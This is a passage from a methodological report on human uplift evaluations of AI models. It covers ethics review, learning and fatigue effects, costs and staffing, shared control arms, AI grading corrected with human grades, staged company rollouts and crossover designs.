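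Review may be useful even though boards reject few studies, because researchers might design a study more carefully when they know a board will read it. Boards reviewing the nurses' study also raised concerns about supervisors' influence, and two asked about the security of the database. These concerns apply to AI evaluations in workplaces, where researchers may record hours of someone's work and an employer may want to see who performed badly.

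The exemption for short, harmless experiments already addresses much of the criticism of ethics review. The federal advisory committee explains that the exemption is meant for research where review would probably add little protection. A one-hour writing task should not need weeks of review, but a few weeks seem reasonable for a study that records people at work for two months. Repeating the same review at many sites is much harder to justify.

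### Ways to shorten the process

Researchers can prepare standard documents before a study is urgent. In the study of nurses, each hospital received a draft application and consent form based on documents that one board had already approved. This allowed a site to apply as soon as two days after receiving them.

An umbrella protocol covers a series of studies. For example, an evaluator might seek approval to pay adults for writing and coding tasks of up to four hours, with or without a commercial AI model, under fixed rules for consent and recordings. A new task within those limits might then need only a brief amendment or a notice to the review board.

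Researchers can also ask a board to approve likely changes in advance. The protocol could allow a newer model from the same provider if its normal safeguards remain on, and require fresh approval if researchers remove the safeguards or start recording participants' voices. Advance approval avoids a delay, but a study that changes models halfway through still measures the effect of a mixture of the two.

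Several sites can rely on a single board. Since 2020 the Common Rule has generally required this for nonexempt, federally supported research at more than one US institution. Before that, this could be hard to arrange. The coordinators of the nurses' study encouraged all 14 hospitals to accept their board's approval, but only one did.

Relying on another board also involves paperwork. Mount Sinai's median time to confirm reliance was 34 days in 2024. In the last quarter of that year, the median from submission to the final approval letter was 86 days, according to the *ISMMS October December 2024 Quarterly Report*. UT Southwestern's monthly medians for studies relying on another board ranged from nine to 45 days. For a low-risk study at two sites, separate reviews might be just as fast. A single board is more useful when there are many sites, because any one of them could otherwise delay the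 study.

Boards can also give urgent studies priority. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, US boards moved applications to the front of the queue, held extra meetings or used special panels, as *A snapshot of U.S. IRB review of COVID-19 research* describes. Dutch committees took a median of 10.5 days to decide on COVID-19 studies. A national AI safety institute could arrange a standing panel for evaluations that inform release decisions, but it would need extra reviewers to avoid delaying other research.

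## Learning and fatigue across sessions

After months of recruiting and ethics review, testing the same people again seems to be the cheapest way to collect more data. But participants learn, remember and tire, and these changes can affect one arm more than the other. The earlier arithmetic for extra tasks leaves these changes out, because it treats a participant's skill as the same on the tenth task as on the first.

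| Change between sessions | If each person works both with and without AI | If separate arms do several sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Remembering a task or its solution | Favors whichever condition comes second | Helps both arms, and shrinks the gap as both near full marks |
| Getting better at the task type | Favors whichever condition comes second | Favors the no-AI arm if people learn more by working unaided |
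| Getting better at using the AI | Favors AI in later sessions | Favors the AI arm in later sessions |
| Keeping ideas or methods the AI supplied | Favors no-AI work done after AI work | Favors the AI arm |
| Tiring | Favors whichever condition comes first | Favors the AI arm if AI makes the work less tiring |
| Losing unaided skill | Favors AI if the unaided work comes later | Favors the no-AI arm on work people still do themselves |

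### Practice at the task

A programmer who has found a bug once can fix it again in minutes. If they use AI only on the second attempt, the time they save by remembering the bug will look like an effect of the AI. Most researchers avoid this by never giving anyone the same task twice, so there is little direct evidence of how large the effect would be.

Using new tasks prevents participants from reusing remembered solutions, but they still get better at that type of task. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) asked 124 online participants to put six objects in order using logical clues. Participants worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without optional help, then alone again. The help came from a simulated AI that revealed one object's correct position per request, for a small deduction in points. The 75 participants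 who never asked for help improved from 2.03 correctly placed objects a minute to 3.86, a 90% increase in a session of about an hour.

A researcher who tested these people first without AI and then with a useless AI would have concluded that the AI nearly doubled their speed. Randomizing the order of the conditions solves this problem only if people learn equally in both. In this experiment, speed rose by 1.95 objects a minute among people assigned to work without help, 1.66 among those offered expensive help and 1.32 among those offered cheap help. The difference between 1.95 and 1.32 is not significant at the 5% level, so it is only weak evidence that help slows learning.

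Practice effects are probably smaller in most evaluations than with these puzzles. The puzzles were new to participants, who saw the solution after each one, and some objects carried recurring marks that hinted at their positions. A developer who has worked on a project for five years has much less left to learn about it.

### Practice with the AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* includes a check on whether developers got better at using AI. METR grouped tasks by how many hours the developer had used the Cursor editor, counting use before and during the study. AI slowed developers by about the same amount throughout the first 50 hours of use, which suggests that unfamiliarity with the editor did not cause the slowdown.

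The check provides less evidence about slower kinds of learning, such as judging which tasks to give to an AI, because hardly any of the developers had used Cursor for more than 50 hours. It also provides little evidence about complete beginners, since most of the developers had already used language models for tens or hundreds of hours.

METR also warns that heavy AI users may lose some of their unaided skill. Suppose a task takes two hours with or without AI. If months of AI use raise the unaided time to two and a half hours, AI will appear to save 20% of the time, even though the task still takes two hours with AI.

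### First-time and practiced users

A model's effect on participants changes as they learn to use AI. This makes it harder to measure what the model does for people today, but researchers who want to know what it will do for people who are used to it need to measure the learning too.

Suppose AI adds 4 points to a first-time user's report and, after long practice, 16 points. A simple learning curve between the two is:

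gain after t hours = 16 − 12 × e^(−t/10)

Here 12 is the maximum gain from practice, and every ten hours of practice closes about 63% of the remaining gap. The table also gives the number of people needed to detect each gain with 80% power, assuming scores have a standard deviation of 20 points.

| Hours of practice before the test | Points gained from AI | People per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 393 |
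| 2 | 6.2 | 165 |
| 5 | 8.7 | 83 |
| 10 | 11.6 | 47 |
| 20 | 14.4 | 31 |
| 50 | 15.9 | 25 |

Studies of the same model could correctly report gains from 4 to 16 points. A study that recruited beginners and averaged their scores over the first ten hours would report a gain of 8.4 points, which matches the gain of neither a beginner nor a practiced user.

A company choosing tools for a two-week project needs results from users' first sessions. Those results could badly understate the risk from an attacker with months to prepare, so a safety team worried about that threat needs results from later sessions.

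Comparing beginners with people who have had ten hours of practice, all using AI, takes about 110 people per group. If the practice also changes how well people work without AI, researchers need to add a group of beginners and a group of practiced people who work without it, and each of the four groups then needs about 219 people.

Retesting the same people months later is cheaper, but the results are harder to interpret. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that participants retested after six months would perform differently because they would be more familiar with language models. METR measured a slowdown in its first developer study and an apparent time saving for the ten developers who returned for the second. Practice may explain some of that change, but the tools, the pay and the mix of tasks had also changed. Researchers could separate the effect of practice from that of better tools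 by giving returning participants the old model on some tasks, if the provider still offers it.

### What people retain after AI help

If people keep what an AI taught them, a later session without AI no longer measures what they could have done without its help. Several experiments from 2026 took the AI away to measure what people had retained.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people in total. Participants solved fraction or reading problems with or without an assistant based on GPT-5, then did three more problems unaided. Each experiment took about 15 minutes.

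In the first experiment, the researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. Participants with AI could pass by copying its answers. Exclusions removed 26% of the control arm but only 3% of the AI arm, so the control arm kept fewer weak participants. The second experiment based exclusions on an unaided pretest, and the gap between the arms in the share of final problems solved fell from 17 percentage points to 6.

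Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 programmers, some with AI and some without, complete two tasks using a code library that was new to them. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. An early pilot had used five tasks, but people with AI finished more of them and so met more of the concepts on the quiz. The researchers cut the number to two to make the groups' experience more equal.

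Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 students up to 35 minutes to study a technical topic and write an essay about it, with or without AI. The students took one unaided test immediately afterward and another about a week later. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), players of a board game had AI help in some rounds but not in others.

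| Task | People analyzed | Unaided test | Effect of earlier AI access, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment (Liu and colleagues) | 305 | Immediately | −0.45 |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | Immediately | −0.20 |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | Immediately | −0.42 |
| New code library (Shen and Tamkin) | 52 | Immediately | −0.74 |
| Board game | 211 | Rounds without AI | +0.08 (not significant) |
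| Technical topic (Contractor and Reyes) | 211 | Immediately | +0.28 |
| Technical topic, second test | 205 | A week later | +0.21 (P = 0.07) |

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) says experiments usually find that people do better work with AI but show flat or reduced ability without it. But Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 other studies and found a positive average effect on learning of 0.19 standard deviations (95% interval 0.08 to 0.29). They note that many experiments on the subject tested specially designed tutors, which may teach better than an ordinary chatbot.

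The results probably differ partly because participants had different goals. The students were told that their main task was to learn, and they earned lottery tickets for correct test answers. The programmers were paid a flat fee and told to finish as fast as they could. In the fractions experiments, pay did not depend on correct answers. Most uplift studies score the work itself, so participants have little reason to learn from the AI. Some of the students' immediate gain may also be spurious, because those with AI broke the rules more often during the first test. Contractor and Reyes estimate that this explains about a fifth of the gain.

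How people use the AI seems to matter too. In the second fractions experiment, people who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of problems unaided, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints and 77% for the control arm. People chose how to use the AI, so these gaps may partly reflect existing differences between the groups.

Das and Chernova (2020), in *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance*, randomized the kind of help 60 people received while playing chess endgames on three consecutive days. Some games were unaided so that the researchers could track the players' skill. Players who saw the computer's best move with the fullest explanations won significantly more of the unaided games than players who had no help, but those who saw only the best move did not. Evaluators should therefore expect more carryover from a system that explains its methods than from one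 that only supplies answers.

None of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether people lose skills they already had. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site from 2018 to 2025. Signs that someone was using AI in place of practice were associated with slower improvement, but not among people who had qualified for major contests. The study is observational, so people who were struggling may simply have turned to AI more.

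### Tiredness, session limits and gaps

There is little direct evidence on tiredness, partly because researchers keep sessions short. The chess sessions took 15 to 20 minutes. The hour-long puzzle experiment included breaks, but Wu and colleagues still excluded 14 of 150 people for repeatedly looking away from the task. In the second fractions experiment, participants in the control arm skipped more problems at the end than at the start, but the later problems were harder, so tiredness may not be the reason.

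Tiredness can distort a comparison when participants choose the order of their work. In METR's first study, developers could have done their no-AI tasks while fresh and left the AI-assisted ones for later, which would have made work with AI look slower. No developer reported doing this, but METR could not rule it out.

AI may also make work less tiring, though METR's developers disagreed about this. Suppose people's scores fall by 6 points over a long day without AI but by only 2 with it. A 10-point benefit from AI in the morning would then grow to 14 points by evening. A study limited to one hour would miss the extra 4 points, which are a real benefit to someone who works all day.

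Gaps between sessions let people recover from fatigue but also forget what they learned. Students in the control arm of Contractor and Reyes answered 57% of questions correctly in the first session and 50% a week later. The benefit of earlier AI access may have shrunk over that week but probably did not vanish, so a week-long washout (a gap meant to let the effects of one condition fade) may be too short.

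Gaps between sessions also give people time to drop out. Contractor and Reyes paid students $5 for attending one session and $50 for attending both, and 97% came back. The students were not told that there would be further tests, and only 5% looked up anything about the topic between sessions. Professionals would expect much more than $50, and a gap of several months gives the provider time to change the model.

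### Training and practice tasks

Researchers can have participants practice before the test. In the example, someone with 20 hours of practice gains 14.4 points from AI, and two more hours would add only 0.3, so the result hardly depends on exactly when they take the test. But at the $50 an hour that METR paid in its second experiment, those 20 hours would cost $1,000 per participant. Many experts would also refuse to practice for that long.

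Training to a set standard, as METR did with Cursor, costs less because quick learners can stop early. It biases the results if only the AI arm has to meet the standard and researchers drop those who fail, because the AI arm then keeps its more able members. Training everyone before randomization, as Active Site did, avoids this bias but teaches the control arm to use a tool it must then do without, which may tempt people to cheat. Cruces and colleagues offered the control arm their tutorial on the assistant only after the task, and 62% were interested.

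A short practice task costs even less. Shen and Tamkin started with a simple programming exercise, which takes users of the platform about four minutes on average and did not involve the new library. The exercise familiarized participants with the interface and measured how fast they worked. A few minutes of practice can keep unfamiliarity with the interface from slowing people down on the first scored task, though it cannot make them skilled AI users.

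### Equivalent task versions

Giving people a new task each time requires tasks of similar difficulty. Suppose version B of a report task is 5 points easier than version A, and AI adds 10 points. If everyone does A without AI and then B with it, AI appears to add 15 points. Assigning the versions at random cancels the 5 points on average, although the difference in difficulty still adds some noise.

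Contractor and Reyes wrote two essay prompts for each topic and randomly chose which one each student answered first. Das and Chernova gave everyone the same chess positions in the same order and never repeated one. This was fair to all the groups, but a rise in wins from one day to the next could have come from learning or from easier positions.

Checking that two versions are equally hard requires a separate study. With a standard deviation of 20 points, estimating the difference in difficulty to within 5 points takes 123 people per version, or 246 in total. If each person does both versions in random order, about 87 people are enough, using the within-person variance of 280 from the earlier example, but even that can be more than the evaluation itself needs.

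Versions of a task that are equally hard for people may not be equally hard for an AI. If one resembles examples in the model's training data, the AI may solve it immediately but do poorly on the other. Researchers therefore need to compare how hard the versions are both with and without AI.

For tests made up of many questions, researchers can use item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each person together. In its simplest form:

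chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

Someone whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and a question one unit harder lowers the chance to 27%. Questions shared by two versions of a test put both versions on the same scale.

Shen and Tamkin tested five versions of their quiz to check that each question had a suitable average score and that scores on it correlated with scores on the whole quiz. In screen recordings of a pilot, they saw people scrolling between questions to work out answers from code shown elsewhere, so they split the quiz across several pages.

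### Why task libraries wear out

Experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested that organizations build shared libraries of tasks, because tasks are expensive to write and check. One cited "huge economies of scale". The experts also recommended asking domain experts and decision-makers, before a study starts, whether its tasks are good stand-ins for the real activity.

A task library becomes less useful as participants become familiar with its tasks. If it has 60 tasks and each study gives every participant ten, an expert can join six studies without repeating a task. If five organizations share the library, recruit from the same small group of experts and each run one study a year, those experts could run out of new tasks in little more than a year. Participants may also describe tasks to colleagues who take part later.

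Tasks become less useful over time even if no participant sees them twice. Once a task and its solution are online, the control arm can find them with a search engine, and developers may train new models on them. Better models also make some tasks too easy to distinguish good users from poor ones.

Researchers can look for leaks by mixing a few old tasks with new ones of the same initial difficulty. If scores with a new model rise much more on the old tasks, those tasks were probably in its training data. Keeping tasks private slows leaks but also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the tasks were realistic or happened to suit the AI.

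## What an evaluation costs in money, staff and months

An evaluator starts paying long before the first participant arrives. A simple budget separates those early costs from the ones that grow with the study:

total cost = fixed costs + people × (cost per person + tasks per person × cost per task)

Fixed costs include designing tasks, building software, obtaining ethics approval and analyzing the results. The cost per person covers finding, screening and training a participant, plus a share of the cost of screening people who never take part. In its first study, for example, METR had about three candidates for each developer it kept. The cost per task covers pay, AI use and grading.

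### Published figures

Most published figures cover only part of an evaluation's cost. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, developers earned $150 an hour for 246 tasks that took two hours on average, which implies about $74,000 in pay. This leaves out METR's staff, the developers' Cursor subscriptions, and up to five hours of training and paperwork per developer. The researchers also labeled 143 hours of screen recordings by hand, in steps of about ten seconds. If labeling took twice as long as the recordings and cost $50 an hour, it would add about $14,000.

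METR paid $50 an hour in its second study and collected more than 800 tasks. If those also averaged two hours, the pay came to about $80,000, so METR got more than three times as many tasks as in its first study for nearly the same money. But the lower rate probably made the data less reliable by worsening the selection bias described earlier.

*CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower costs for a coding study in which people worked both with and without AI. The 45 participants were students and recent graduates, who received about $40 each, or $1,800 in total. GitHub Copilot, the AI coding assistant, cost $480 for 34 accounts, and the other 11 participants had free education accounts. Each person did four tasks with a limit of one hour per task, and the pay works out at roughly $12 an hour. At METR's original rate, the same hours would have cost about $22,000. The figures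 leave out the work of writing 45 task templates, testing them on several AI models and having experts review the results.

Crowd workers are cheap even in large numbers. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) budgets for a planned study in which 750 people each take part in a one-hour discussion. Paying participants would cost $9,000 to $11,250, AI use $200 to $400, and human facilitators for one of the five conditions $2,000 to $3,000. AI use is less than 3% of this budget, which omits the research team's salaries and Prolific's recruitment fee.

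Specialists cost more, especially through a recruitment company. In *Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment* (2026), health professionals had two short conversations with simulated patients and filled in surveys. Those recruited directly received $25 and the 24 who came through a recruitment company received $42, though the company also checked eligibility and handled the payments.

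An evaluator might instead budget for each new model. Fifty one-hour tasks at $200 an hour cost $10,000 for one model, with one person per task and no comparison arm. Writing new tasks costs extra. A developer that releases a few models a year might be able to afford this, but with 50 independent results per model, the minimum detectable difference between two models is 0.56 standard deviations. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations takes 393 results per model, or about $157,000 in participant pay for both models.

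The Active Site laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, according to a METR-published essay by one of the trial's organizers. The essay does not itemize the figure. Each participant could attend 39 four-hour sessions, so the trial cost about $80 per participant for each scheduled hour.

| Study | People | Cost | What the figure covers | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned crowd-worker study | 750 | $11,000 to $15,000 | Pay, AI use and facilitators | $15 to $20 |
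| CentaurEval | 45 | $2,280 | Pay and AI use | $51 |
| METR's first study | 16 | $74,000 | Pay for tasks | $4,600 |
| Active Site trial | 153 | $1.9 million | The trial, not itemized | $12,400 |

The costs per person vary more than 600-fold, mostly because the studies differed in how long people worked, their hourly pay and which costs the researchers counted. The CentaurEval figure is not a reliable guide to the whole budget for a study of professionals.

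### How many tasks to give each person

Once the fixed costs are paid, an evaluator can spend the rest on more people or on more tasks per person. As shown earlier, the variance of the estimated effect in a parallel design is 2 × (B + W/m) / n, with n people per arm, m tasks each, between-person variance B and within-person variance W. The money left after fixed costs pays for 2n people, each costing P + mT, where P is the cost per person and T the cost per task. For a given budget, the variance is therefore proportional to:

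(B + W/m) × (P + mT) = BP + WT + mBT + WP/m

Only the last two terms depend on m. The third grows with each extra task and the fourth shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal:

best number of tasks per person = √[(P / T) × (W / B)]

*Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* describes the same formula, which medical statisticians use to decide how many patients to recruit at each hospital or clinic. Each clinic corresponds to a person in an AI evaluation, and each patient to a task.

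In the example of the report marked out of 100, B is 120 and W is 280. Suppose it costs $800 to find, screen and train each professional, and $200 for each report ($150 for an hour's work, $5 for AI use and $45 for grading). The best number of reports per professional is then √(800/200 × 280/120), or about three. The table shows what it costs to detect a 10-point effect with 80% power, excluding fixed costs.

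| Reports per person | People per arm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 | $126,000 |
| 2 | 41 | $98,400 |
| 3 | 34 | $95,200 |
| 4 | 30 | $96,000 |
| 5 | 28 | $100,800 |
| 10 | 24 | $134,400 |

Collecting two to five reports costs within 6% of the minimum, so the evaluator does not need precise estimates of the variances. *Employing multiple synchronous outcome samples per subject to improve study efficiency* gives a medical example in which the total cost also changes little near the minimum. At 60 per patient and 10 per measurement, the study was cheapest with four measurements per patient, at a total of 8,400. It cost 8,640 with three measurements and 12,180 with one.

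The best number of tasks per person depends heavily on the cost of recruiting each person. If recruiting a specialist costs $2,000 and each task costs $50, the formula gives about ten tasks. For a crowd worker who costs $2 to recruit and $15 per task, it gives less than one, so each person should do a single task. The total budget and fixed costs don't affect this number, so an evaluator who receives more money should recruit more people rather than give each person more tasks.

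The formula does not account for learning or tiredness, so an evaluator who expects either to matter should choose the lower end of the range over which the cost is about the same.

### Money or staff

METR's essay argues that talent, and excellent operations staff in particular, limits large trials more than cost does. Four people gave the Active Site trial their full attention for over a year. They designed and piloted laboratory tasks, obtained ethics approval, recruited 153 people and ran the trial for eight weeks. For comparison, the essay estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark of laboratory troubleshooting questions, cost $0.4 million and that LAB-Bench, a broader biology benchmark, cost $2.9 million.

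A benchmark can test many models, whereas a trial covers only the models its participants used. According to the essay, however, models now outperform experts on most biology benchmarks within months, after which these benchmarks are much less useful for ruling out danger. This narrows the gap between benchmarks and trials in cost per year of useful life, but a developer can still run an old benchmark on a new model in an afternoon.

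The trial shows why operations staff matter. Hong and colleagues had to supply a working laboratory with equipment and materials, including irrelevant ones that participants had to learn to avoid. They provided laptops that blocked email and messaging, and they blocked language models on the control arm's network. People in the AI arm each sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or about 69,000 in total with full attendance. Reading those at one a minute would take 1,150 hours, which is more than half a year of one person's working time.

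But staff also account for much of the cost. If each of the four people costs $200,000 a year to employ, a year of their time comes to $800,000, or 42% of the published $1.9 million total, assuming that total includes salaries. An evaluator with enough money could hire more people, but probably not people who have run such a trial before.

A leading AI company or a government could easily afford $1.9 million, but academics often could not. According to the planned crowd-worker study, $11,000 to $15,000 is feasible for a standard research grant, and the Active Site trial cost more than 100 times as much.

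Money is also a bigger constraint when a trial needs more statistical power. Detecting a doubling of the completion rate in the Active Site trial would have required about 640 participants. According to the essay, most of the costs were fixed. If three quarters of the $1.9 million were fixed and the rest rose in proportion to the number of participants, a trial of 640 people would cost about $3.4 million. If only half were fixed, it would cost about $4.9 million. A trial of that size would also need a much larger laboratory or several rounds of participants.

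The staffing lesson is therefore convincing for long laboratory trials with a wealthy sponsor. It applies less to coding studies like CentaurEval, where software set up each participant's workspace and tested the finished programs automatically. METR's first study also needed no laboratory. Lijo estimates that it needed 88 developers to detect a 10% change in task time, and task pay alone for that many would have been about $400,000. Money could easily limit a study of that kind more than staffing would.

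### Models that change before the results arrive

The Active Site trial began on June 26, 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results on February 18, 2026, nearly eight months later. Four new frontier models came out during the trial. AI companies typically release a model only days or a few weeks after they finish training it, so a trial this long cannot inform the decision to release the model it tests.

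METR's essay proposes running large trials on a separate schedule, perhaps twice a year, to check whether the quicker benchmarks are good guides to risk. Developers would still run the benchmarks on every model. If a trial later showed that a model was more dangerous than expected, its developer could tighten the safeguards. This works only when the developer can reverse its decision. A developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, cannot take back the copies others have downloaded.

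Two trials a year would cost $3.8 million at the Active Site trial's price. If four people needed a year to prepare each trial, two teams would have to work in parallel, unless experience made the work faster. According to the essay, experience is likely to do so, but trials with expert teams will be harder to run than trials with novices.

The provider may also update the model during a study, or change its safety filters, standing instructions or tools, without the researchers knowing. Paskov and colleagues distinguish two cases. If everyone's system changes at once, a comparison between the arms can still be valid, but it measures the effect of a changing product. If participants have different versions at the same time, the AI arm no longer receives one consistent treatment.

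The risk that the model changes during a study is small for a one-hour task and much larger for a study that lasts months. Providers could guarantee a fixed version and give each version of the model and its settings an identifier, so that researchers would notice a change. Without that guarantee, researchers can send the same test prompts every day and look for sudden changes in the replies, though they would notice a change only after it had affected participants. For sensitive models, the experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested access through secure research environments.

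Using a fixed model version keeps the treatment constant, but the result can still go out of date. Testing the next model requires new participants, which would cost another $95,200 per model in the example above. Reusing the old control arm is tempting because it would halve that cost.

### Sharing tasks and control arms

Fixed costs are the easiest to share. If a set of tasks costs $100,000 to design and test, five organizations can split the cost and pay $20,000 each. They can reuse the tasks until participants or models become too familiar with them. One expert also suggested to Paskov and colleagues that researchers try out tasks on AI agents before paying participants. An agent may find an unclear instruction or an unintended shortcut for a few dollars. Agents cannot replace real participants, and neither can simulated users.

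Testing several models in one trial takes fewer participants than testing each separately, because all the AI arms can share one control arm. With 63 people per arm, four separate trials need 504 people, while one trial with four AI arms and a shared control arm needs 315.

Making the control arm larger saves a few more participants, because every comparison uses it. With k AI arms, the best control arm is √k times the size of each AI arm, a standard rule that Bofill Roig, Glimm and colleagues (2024) discuss in *Optimal allocation strategies in platform trials with continuous endpoints*. For four models, this means 95 people in the control arm and 47 in each AI arm, or 283 in total, which is 44% fewer than in four separate trials. The number of people working without AI falls by a larger share, from 252 to 95.

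If the 95 people in the shared control arm happen to be unusually weak, all four models will look better than they are. The design is also poor at ranking the models. With 47 people in each AI arm, it can detect only differences of at least 0.58 standard deviations between two models, and differences between good models are probably much smaller.

METR's essay says that adding another AI model is straightforward once researchers have recruited participants. This is true if participants may choose among several models, as they could in the Active Site trial, but such a trial measures the effect of the whole selection. Estimating each model's effect separately requires another arm and, in this example, 47 more people.

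The essay also suggests a continuous trial, in which new participants join as new models appear. This resembles a platform trial in medicine, where treatments can enter and leave while the trial continues. To avoid recruiting new control patients, researchers can compare a new treatment with control patients who joined before it was available. *On model-based time trend adjustments in platform trials with non-concurrent controls* warns that this can bias the comparison if patients, standard care or other conditions have changed in the meantime.

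Conditions change quickly in AI evaluations. Say the control arm averages 50 points in January. By July, search engines have added better AI summaries, and a new control arm would average 55. If people using a new model in July average 60, the model adds 5 points. Comparing them with the January controls doubles the estimate to 10, and pooling equal numbers of January and July controls gives 7.5.

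Researchers can correct for this by including the period in the statistical model, which uses the arms that ran in both periods to estimate how much scores shifted. According to Bofill Roig and colleagues, the correction is unbiased if the shift adds the same amount to every score, whichever arm it comes from. This is a risky assumption in a study of AI, because people who use AI may improve with practice while people in the control arm do not. *Statistical Modeling to Adjust for Time Trends in Adaptive Platform Trials* notes that these designs also require extensive computer simulations, which add to the fixed costs.

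Timing limits the savings from sharing controls, even when researchers use only controls from the same period. Bofill Roig and colleagues studied a trial with a fixed total number of patients and a second treatment that arrives late, and looked for the design that makes the less precise of the two estimates as precise as possible. If the second treatment arrives after half the patients have joined, the best design is two trials in a row, each with its own control arm. Sharing controls therefore works best for models released within a few weeks of each other.

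### Grading with AI and correcting it with human grades

An AI grader can mark thousands of reports for little money, but its errors may favor one arm. AI graders tend to prefer longer answers, confident answers and their own output (Arawjo, 2026, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*). AI-assisted reports may well be longer, sound more confident and include text from the same model as the grader. If a grader gives these reports 2 extra points, a study with 500 reports per arm and a standard deviation of 20 points would find a statistically significant effect about 35% of the time even if AI had no effect.

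In Arawjo's simulations, for many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of a false positive was highest when agreement between AI and human grading was "almost perfect". Researchers often cite close agreement of this kind to defend AI grading. But a 2-point bias hardly affects agreement when reports differ by 20 points or more, and when a grader makes few random errors, a small bias is probably easier to mistake for a real effect.

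The solution is to have people grade a random sample from each arm and use it to correct the AI's average. The method is called prediction-powered inference, and its simplest form is:

corrected average = average AI grade for all reports + average of (human grade − AI grade) in the sample

If an AI grader's average score is 68 and human graders score a sample of the same work 3 points lower on average, the corrected average is 65. Applying the correction separately to each arm removes a bias toward AI-assisted work. The correction also adds uncertainty, because the human-graded sample may not represent the AI's errors exactly.

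The value of the AI grades depends on ρ², the squared correlation between human and AI grades. If people grade h of M reports and the analysis gives the AI grades their best weight, the result is as precise as the following number of human grades:

equivalent human grades = h / [1 − ρ² × (1 − h/M)]

| ρ² | Equivalent human grades (100 of 500 reports graded by people) |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 119 |
| 0.4 | 147 |
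| 0.8 | 278 |
| 0.95 | 417 |

Arawjo considers an AI grader worthwhile when ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use when it is below 0.2. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human grades to calculate results, but this minimum is not a recommended number.

When participants are expensive, an AI grader with a ρ² of 0.4 saves too little money to justify the lost precision. Grading the other 400 reports by hand would cost $18,000 at $45 each. Leaving them to the AI grader saves that money but gives the precision of 147 hand-graded reports instead of 500, after the evaluator has already paid for all 500. AI grading makes more sense when grading costs more than the participants do, or for material people would otherwise never read, such as the 69,000 prompts in the Active Site trial.

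### Company rollouts

A company that introduces a tool in stages can run a large experiment at little extra cost, because it already pays the participants and its software often records their output. The largest example is *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025), which combines experiments at Microsoft, the consulting company Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. The companies gave randomly chosen developers or teams earlier access to GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested code as people typed. The main outcome was the number of pull requests, or proposed code changes, that developers completed each week.

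| Company | Developers | Experiment | Effect of using Copilot | Standard error | Weight in combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,746 | September 2022 to April 2023 | +27% | 13 points | 64% |
| Accenture | 320 | July to December 2023 | +18% | 19 points | 30% |
| Electronics manufacturer | 3,054 | September to October 2023 | +54% | 43 points | 6% |
| Combined | 4,867 | | +26% | 10 points | 100% |

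Cui and colleagues explain in an appendix that the combined number is lower than the sum because they excluded some people, including 225 at Microsoft, most of whom were not software developers.

Even with nearly 5,000 developers, the 95% interval for the combined effect runs from about 6% to 46%. The minimum detectable effect is 29%, which is larger than the effect the study found. Detecting a 10% increase with the same design would take about 40,000 developers.

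Developers' weekly output varies widely. At Microsoft, developers completed an average of 0.86 pull requests a week before the experiment, with a standard deviation of 1.49, and in most weeks a developer completed none.

Low use of the tool at first was just as damaging. In the first two weeks at Microsoft, only 8.5% of the developers with access signed up, while 0.5% of the control arm had access for work on related products. With a gap of only 8 percentage points in use between the arms, a trial needs more than 150 times as many people as it would if everyone followed their assignment. Reminder emails in February 2023 raised use to 42.5%, which reduced the multiple to about six. But in April the company ended the experiment early because people in the control arm were asking for Copilot.

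The electronics manufacturer had the most developers but contributed the least information. Everyone there had access to Copilot within about six weeks, which left little time to compare developers with and without it.

Researchers also have little control over what happens inside the company. Accenture abandoned another experiment after layoffs affected 42% of the participants. The rough estimate from that experiment was a 39% fall in pull requests, with a standard error of 37 points. Including it lowers the combined effect from 26% to 21%.

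Accenture's main experiment had only 320 developers but contributed 30% of the weight, probably because the company offered training and asked managers to promote Copilot. More than 60% of the developers with access were using it within two months. Raising the gap in use from 40 to 80 percentage points improves precision as much as quadrupling the number of developers, so a company planning a staged rollout should spend money on training and reminders before it adds more teams. It should also agree in advance how long the control arm will wait for access.

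## Crossover designs that compare each person with themselves

Recruiting and training people account for much of an evaluation's cost, so a design that needs fewer people can be much cheaper. In a two-period crossover, researchers randomly choose half the participants to do one task with AI and then another without it. The other half work without AI first and then with it. Researchers subtract each person's unaided score from their score with AI, then average these differences to estimate the treatment effect.

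Subtracting each participant's unaided score from their score with AI removes differences in ability between participants. Suppose one participant would score 70 points unaided and another 40, and AI adds 10 points for both. Apart from noise, the subtraction gives 10 points for each participant, so the 30-point gap between them does not affect the estimate.

### How many people a crossover saves

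The saving depends on ρ, the correlation between a person's two scores. It is 1 if one score predicts the other perfectly and 0 if it gives no help. When scores have the same standard deviation σ in both conditions, the variance of one person's difference is:

σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

With N people, the average difference has a variance of 2σ²(1 − ρ)/N. A parallel design with the same N people has N/2 in each arm, which gives a variance of 4σ²/N. The required number of people is proportional to the variance, so:

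people in a crossover / people in a parallel design = (1 − ρ) / 2

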